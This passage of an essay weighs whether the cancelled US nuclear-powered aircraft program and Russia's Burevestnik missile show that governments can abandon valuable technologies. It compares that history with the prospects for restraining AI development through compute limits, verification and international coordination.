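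Maas writes that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. Nuclear weapons still exist because a few states carried on. A technology can be inevitable even when most programs to build it are abandoned, if it takes only one builder. The nuclear-powered aircraft is better evidence against inevitability in this respect, since the Soviet Union gave up on it as well.

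### Failure or restraint?

The main objection to lists like Maas's is that many of the entries are technologies that failed, and dropping a machine that doesn't work isn't restraint. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* gives some reason to expect many such cases. It argues that American weapons programs often start from inflated promises, partly because program managers exaggerate to win funding and partly because military culture discourages doubt. The Army's Future Combat Systems, a network of vehicles, drones and sensors, cost at least $19 billion before it was cancelled. If the promises were false, stopping the program corrected a mistake, which is little evidence of whether governments would give up a technology that worked.

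Maas replies that hindsight makes abandoned technologies look less viable than they were. People remember the weapons that states built and the failures of arms control, but they pay little attention to projects that were never completed. When they come across one, they tend to assume that it "probably was never viable", and that states would have raced to build it if they had seen any chance of success. He concedes that decision-makers did sometimes think a technology was unworkable, too expensive or redundant.

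The aircraft's history supports about half of this reply. Popular accounts do exaggerate how impossible the aircraft was, but Smithsonian magazine reports that many physicists of the time, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought nuclear flight "perhaps bordered on lunacy" with the technology they had. Correcting the exaggeration shows that the government could probably have had a nuclear aircraft and decided it wasn't worth having, not that it abandoned the aircraft because of the danger.

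Whether Kennedy's decision to cancel the program counts as restraint depends on the definition. Maas counts any indefinite decision to hold back, whatever the reason, so Kennedy's qualifies. AI Impacts sets a stricter test for what it calls a resisted temptation. Concerns about harms "not imminently accruing to the decision-maker", such as risks to distant people, must have outweighed the incentive. Kennedy's decision fails that test because he was weighing the government's own money against its own military needs. Maas's definition is enough to refute the universal claim, but anyone hoping that a government will give up a useful AI system because it endangers other people needs cases that pass the stricter test.

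AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* acknowledges that in those cases it is often unclear who was tempted. Society as a whole might have gained from faster vaccine trials or more nuclear plants, but no particular company or agency could have captured most of the benefit. The aircraft largely avoids this weakness because the Air Force and its contractors clearly wanted it. They asked for the money repeatedly and eventually lost. However, the people who turned them down were not very tempted themselves.

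Grace would give the distinction between failure and restraint less weight. She points out that nobody needs willpower to avoid building a machine that is bad for its owner. If advanced AI would probably destroy its builders, declining to build it is ordinary good sense, and the aircraft is a good precedent. But she acknowledges that the people in charge may wrongly believe the machine would be good for them. The Pentagon's reviewers could compare the aircraft's predicted weight and speed with what a bomber needed. For her argument to hold, the builders of AI would similarly have to judge it too dangerous before they find out by experience.

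Maas's phrase "risk concerns and costs" overstates how much those two factors explain the aircraft's cancellation. Cost mattered mainly because Kennedy expected so little in return, and fear of accidents made the program more awkward but did not stop it. The phrase also omits missiles and the lack of a military requirement, which explain much more. The National Interest's *The Dream of Nuclear Powered Aircraft Was More Like a Flying Chernobyl* is more accurate because it includes doubts about the future of manned bombers alongside accidents and expense. Maas's list would be more accurate if it said that nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of poor performance, high costs and better missiles.

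## How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The aircraft is a counterexample to the claim that people build every valuable technology they can, but someone can believe AI is inevitable without accepting that claim. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a narrower claim in *The future of AI is already written*, which is the most serious challenge to using the aircraft as a precedent. They have a commercial interest in the conclusion because their company, Mechanize, aims to automate human jobs. The essay was published on the company's website and ends by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable".

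### The conditional claim

Barnett and colleagues think technologies appear soon after their prerequisites do, largely regardless of what people decide. One of their examples is the jet engine. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany developed it independently and ran their first engines about a month apart in 1937.

They accept that societies sometimes hold a technology back, which they argue is easy when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price. But they argue that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", although governments may manage to delay or regulate it. They use this conditional claim to explain the usual counterexamples. The United States could nearly give up on nuclear power because it had coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, since they are orders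 of magnitude more powerful than other explosives, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop the spread. They concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but reply that it would take decades or centuries to give a country a real advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation.

The essay does not mention the nuclear-powered aircraft, which would have failed this test. Its advantages would not have come quickly, since planners kept putting the first flight about five years away. Its range was overwhelming, but the Pentagon found that the aircraft as a whole offered no substantial improvement. Missiles and refueled bombers were also good substitutes. The cancellation is therefore consistent with the essay's conditional claim. The Soviet program also fits the essay's account of parallel invention, because both countries flew a reactor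 in an ordinary bomber, struggled with the shielding and gave up.

However, the test is much easier to apply in hindsight. In 1953 the first American ICBM was still six years from service, and for most of the decade the Air Force assumed that missiles would not overtake the bomber. Anyone who says that advanced AI will have no good substitute is making the same kind of forecast.

Many of the essay's historical examples also concern technologies that already existed. Catholic monarchies tried to control printing presses, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States restricted strong encryption in the 1990s. These efforts to stop a technology from spreading all failed, but they are weaker evidence about whether governments can stop one before anyone has built it, as happened with the aircraft.

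### How much the cancellation should change anyone's mind

The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the cancellation was under each view. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it had a 5 percent chance under the universal claim and a 90 percent chance under a view that allows for restraint. The evidence then favors the second view by 0.90/0.05, or 18 to 1. A reader who started out evenly divided between the two should end up about 95 percent confident that restraint is possible.

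Now suppose cancellation had an 85 percent chance under the conditional claim, because the aircraft was slow to arrive and had substitutes. The ratio is then 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06 to 1, and the reader who started at 50 percent moves to just over 51 percent. Reaching a ratio of 18 to 1 would take about fifty independent cancellations of this kind.

Both ratios depend on debatable choices. A reader who thinks the aircraft looked fast and irreplaceable in 1953 might lower the 85 percent to 60 percent, which would raise the second ratio to 1.5. The first ratio is probably too high, because Maas searched for abandoned technologies. If each of 100 technologies had an independent 5 percent chance of cancellation, the chance that at least one was cancelled would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent.

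A much better test than the aircraft would be a technology that promised quick and very large gains, had no substitute, and was abandoned anyway. If that outcome had a 5 percent chance under the conditional claim and a 40 percent chance under the restraint view, one such case would favor the restraint view by 8 to 1.

### Feature by feature

Maas himself wrote that past restraint seems to have been easier when a technology had a long and uncertain path to any payoff, with no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022, he thought these conditions were absent or weaker in AI.

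The aircraft's development was long and unprofitable, and the program had nearly a single owner. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission shared it, but both answered to the president, who could end it in one budget message. Public dislike mattered little, since most of the opposition came from scientists and officials.

| Feature | Nuclear-powered aircraft | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
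| Useful products along the way | Reactor and materials research, but nothing to sell or deploy | Chatbots, coding agents and other products in daily use |
| Funders and developers | One government on each side of the Cold War | Many companies and investors, and several governments |
| Private revenue | Government contracts only | Subscriptions and sales to businesses |
| Ease of copying | A rival had to build its own reactor and aircraft | Anyone can copy a model's files |
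| Substitutes | Missiles, submarines and refueled bombers | Narrower AI tools, for some purposes |
| Visible performance | Disappointing on paper, and never shown in flight | Impressive to users, with dangers that are harder to see |

Kennedy could stop the aircraft by declining to pay for it, because it had no other customer. No president or legislature can end AI development that way, because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI data centers, and ChatGPT alone had hundreds of millions of weekly users by 2025.

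Another large difference is that trained AI models are easy to copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not Matthew Barnett of Mechanize) writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, take up about one terabyte for the top open models and fit on a portable drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

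Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies have released the weights of capable models for anyone to download. Governments could still stop companies from training stronger models, but they could not take back the ones already released.

AI does have one physical bottleneck, which is its chips. A handful of factories make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and most of those chips sit in relatively few large data centers. Peter Barnett describes a halt that uses this bottleneck. Governments would ban training above a set amount of computation, move large groups of chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, and let other countries check their compliance. That is far more complicated than cancelling the aircraft, but much more practical than trying to find every copy of a model.

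The aircraft's poor performance pushed officials toward stopping the program. Engineers could calculate its weight and speed, and officials could see that these did not meet a bomber's requirements. AI's performance encourages more investment because users can see how well it works, but its dangers are harder to measure. Peter Barnett warns that governments may recognize a point of no return only after they have passed it.

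The most important point of comparison may be whether a substitute exists. Barnett and colleagues argue that AI tools cannot replace fully autonomous AI. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Aguirre hopes that "tool AI" could supply many of the same benefits without combining high capability, generality and autonomy in one system. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, thinks such a plan would involve more painful trade-offs than its supporters hope. If Aguirre is right, tool AI could reduce the need for the most dangerous kind of AI much as missiles reduced the need for a nuclear-powered bomber, but the aircraft program has little bearing on AI if Barnett and colleagues are right that there is no such substitute.

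### Rivals, lobbies and sudden stops

The aircraft comparison is stronger against two common reasons for thinking that nobody can stop AI: foreign competition and the power of the industry. Competition and lobbying had kept the aircraft program going for years. Kennedy still cancelled it 67 days after taking office because he thought it was a poor use of money, even though it had powerful supporters and the Soviets might fly a nuclear aircraft first.

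AI companies are likely to be a tougher lobby than the aircraft program's backers were. Few people outside that program depended on it, but Peter Barnett expects AI companies to gain political power as the economy, the military and ordinary people come to depend on their products.

*Aviation Week*'s false 1958 report of a Soviet nuclear-powered bomber is a good reason to check claims about a rival's progress. The lesson applies best to secret AI projects because outsiders can't inspect them, just as they couldn't inspect the reported bomber. If a rival publishes its model's weights, anyone can test the model.

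Kennedy also had a much easier decision than governments would face over dangerous AI. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with two countries that could race to build superintelligent AI. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if the first country builds it first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the first country expects its rival to rush, it should rush too, since 50 percent is better than 60 and it would rather win. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10 percent to 50, and it can easily be better to hold back too.

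This is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is each player's best choice if they expect the other to cooperate. Carlsmith considers it more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. He adds that real governments may not behave this way, especially if one does not believe in the danger.

Kennedy could cancel the aircraft whatever the Soviets did, without a treaty or inspectors, because a Soviet nuclear-powered bomber would not have made the American one much more useful or stopped American missiles from reaching their targets. The cancellation therefore shows that even during an arms race a government will drop a weapon it no longer needs, but not that two rivals can trust each other enough to give up something both still want.

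Peter Barnett thinks lasting restraint on AI would require trust, or a way to verify compliance without it. He cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites. Those treaties are a closer precedent for verifying compliance than the cancelled aircraft.

Many proposals for AI would not end it permanently, however. Carlsmith uses the term "capability restraint" to mean holding back AI's abilities to allow time to make it safe. He estimates that another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, because people die of other causes in the meantime and other catastrophes remain possible. He thinks each additional year would easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He would rather have developers meet a safety standard before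 each new stage than have one long pause. In 1959 the Pentagon refused to approve test flights but kept paying for better reactors, which was closer to this approach than Kennedy's cancellation was.

If an AI developer chose to stop training for a week or two to fix a security problem, it would show that companies can interrupt valuable work for safety, which was not Kennedy's reason for cancelling the aircraft. But the developer would have a strong incentive to resume, so a short pause would be weak evidence that it would stop if it could not fix the problem.

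### Whether abandonment lasts

Even a firm decision to stop can lose its effect when another country decides differently. The United States also abandoned Project Pluto, a nuclear ramjet missile that had no crew to shield and got closer to working than the aircraft did. According to NPR's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026), engineers tested Pluto's reactor on a railroad car in Nevada in 1964. The reactor could run for five minutes and produced 513 megawatts, enough for more than 35,000 pounds of thrust.

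The program ended that year, and accounts differ on why. *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*, from the Washington research center CSIS, attributes the ending to unresolved environmental and safety concerns. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, by two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attributes it to Congress's doubts about the program's military purpose and rules out technical reasons. If CSIS is right, Pluto is a better precedent for AI than the aircraft, because the government gave up a promising weapon largely for fear of the harm it might do.

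Russia has since taken up the idea with the Burevestnik missile. Before 2020, more than a dozen launches failed, though American intelligence counted at least two of them as partial successes. In August 2019, an explosion killed at least five people while a crew was recovering a test missile. Russia's military chief said the missile flew 14,000 kilometers in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025. Norway confirmed the test but not the distance. The Russian figures imply an average speed of about 930 kilometers an hour, which matches the 575 miles (925 kilometers) an hour that the MIT researchers calculated from the missile's size and shape. NPR writes that, if the researchers' analysis is correct, this was the first flight of any nuclear-powered aircraft.

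The same analysis suggests how Russia avoided the American bomber's worst problem. The Burevestnik probably uses a direct-cycle turbojet, as General Electric's design did, but it carries no crew and is only about nine and a half meters long. Its reactor needs to produce roughly 4.3 megawatts at cruise, about a twenty-fifth of the XNJ140's power. Nuclear flight probably hasn't been abandoned, although no one has revived the crewed bomber.

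Vladimir Putin announced after the October flight that testing was complete and ordered preparations for deployment, but the announcement was premature. In August 2026, *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season* (Nilsen, 2026) reported that ships and aircraft were in place around Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia tests the missile. A Norwegian analyst told The Insider that everything seemed ready for more flights (*Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile*, 2026).

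The Burevestnik suggests that a good substitute may not be enough to keep a technology abandoned. Having a substitute made nuclear flight easy for Kennedy to give up, but it did not stop Russia from wanting it later. CSIS points out that Russia can already do the same job with ICBMs, and it doubts Russia's explanation that the new missile is needed to get past American defenses.

Russia's revival of nuclear flight came more than fifty years after Pluto ended. A halt to AI might not last nearly as long, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Peter Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slower rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 400 in five years. At the faster rate, it would need about 30 in two years. He therefore thinks governments would probably have to restrict some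 AI research to make a halt last more than a few months. Kennedy, by contrast, could keep paying for research on reactors and materials, because nobody could turn the results into a bomber without another large and expensive program.
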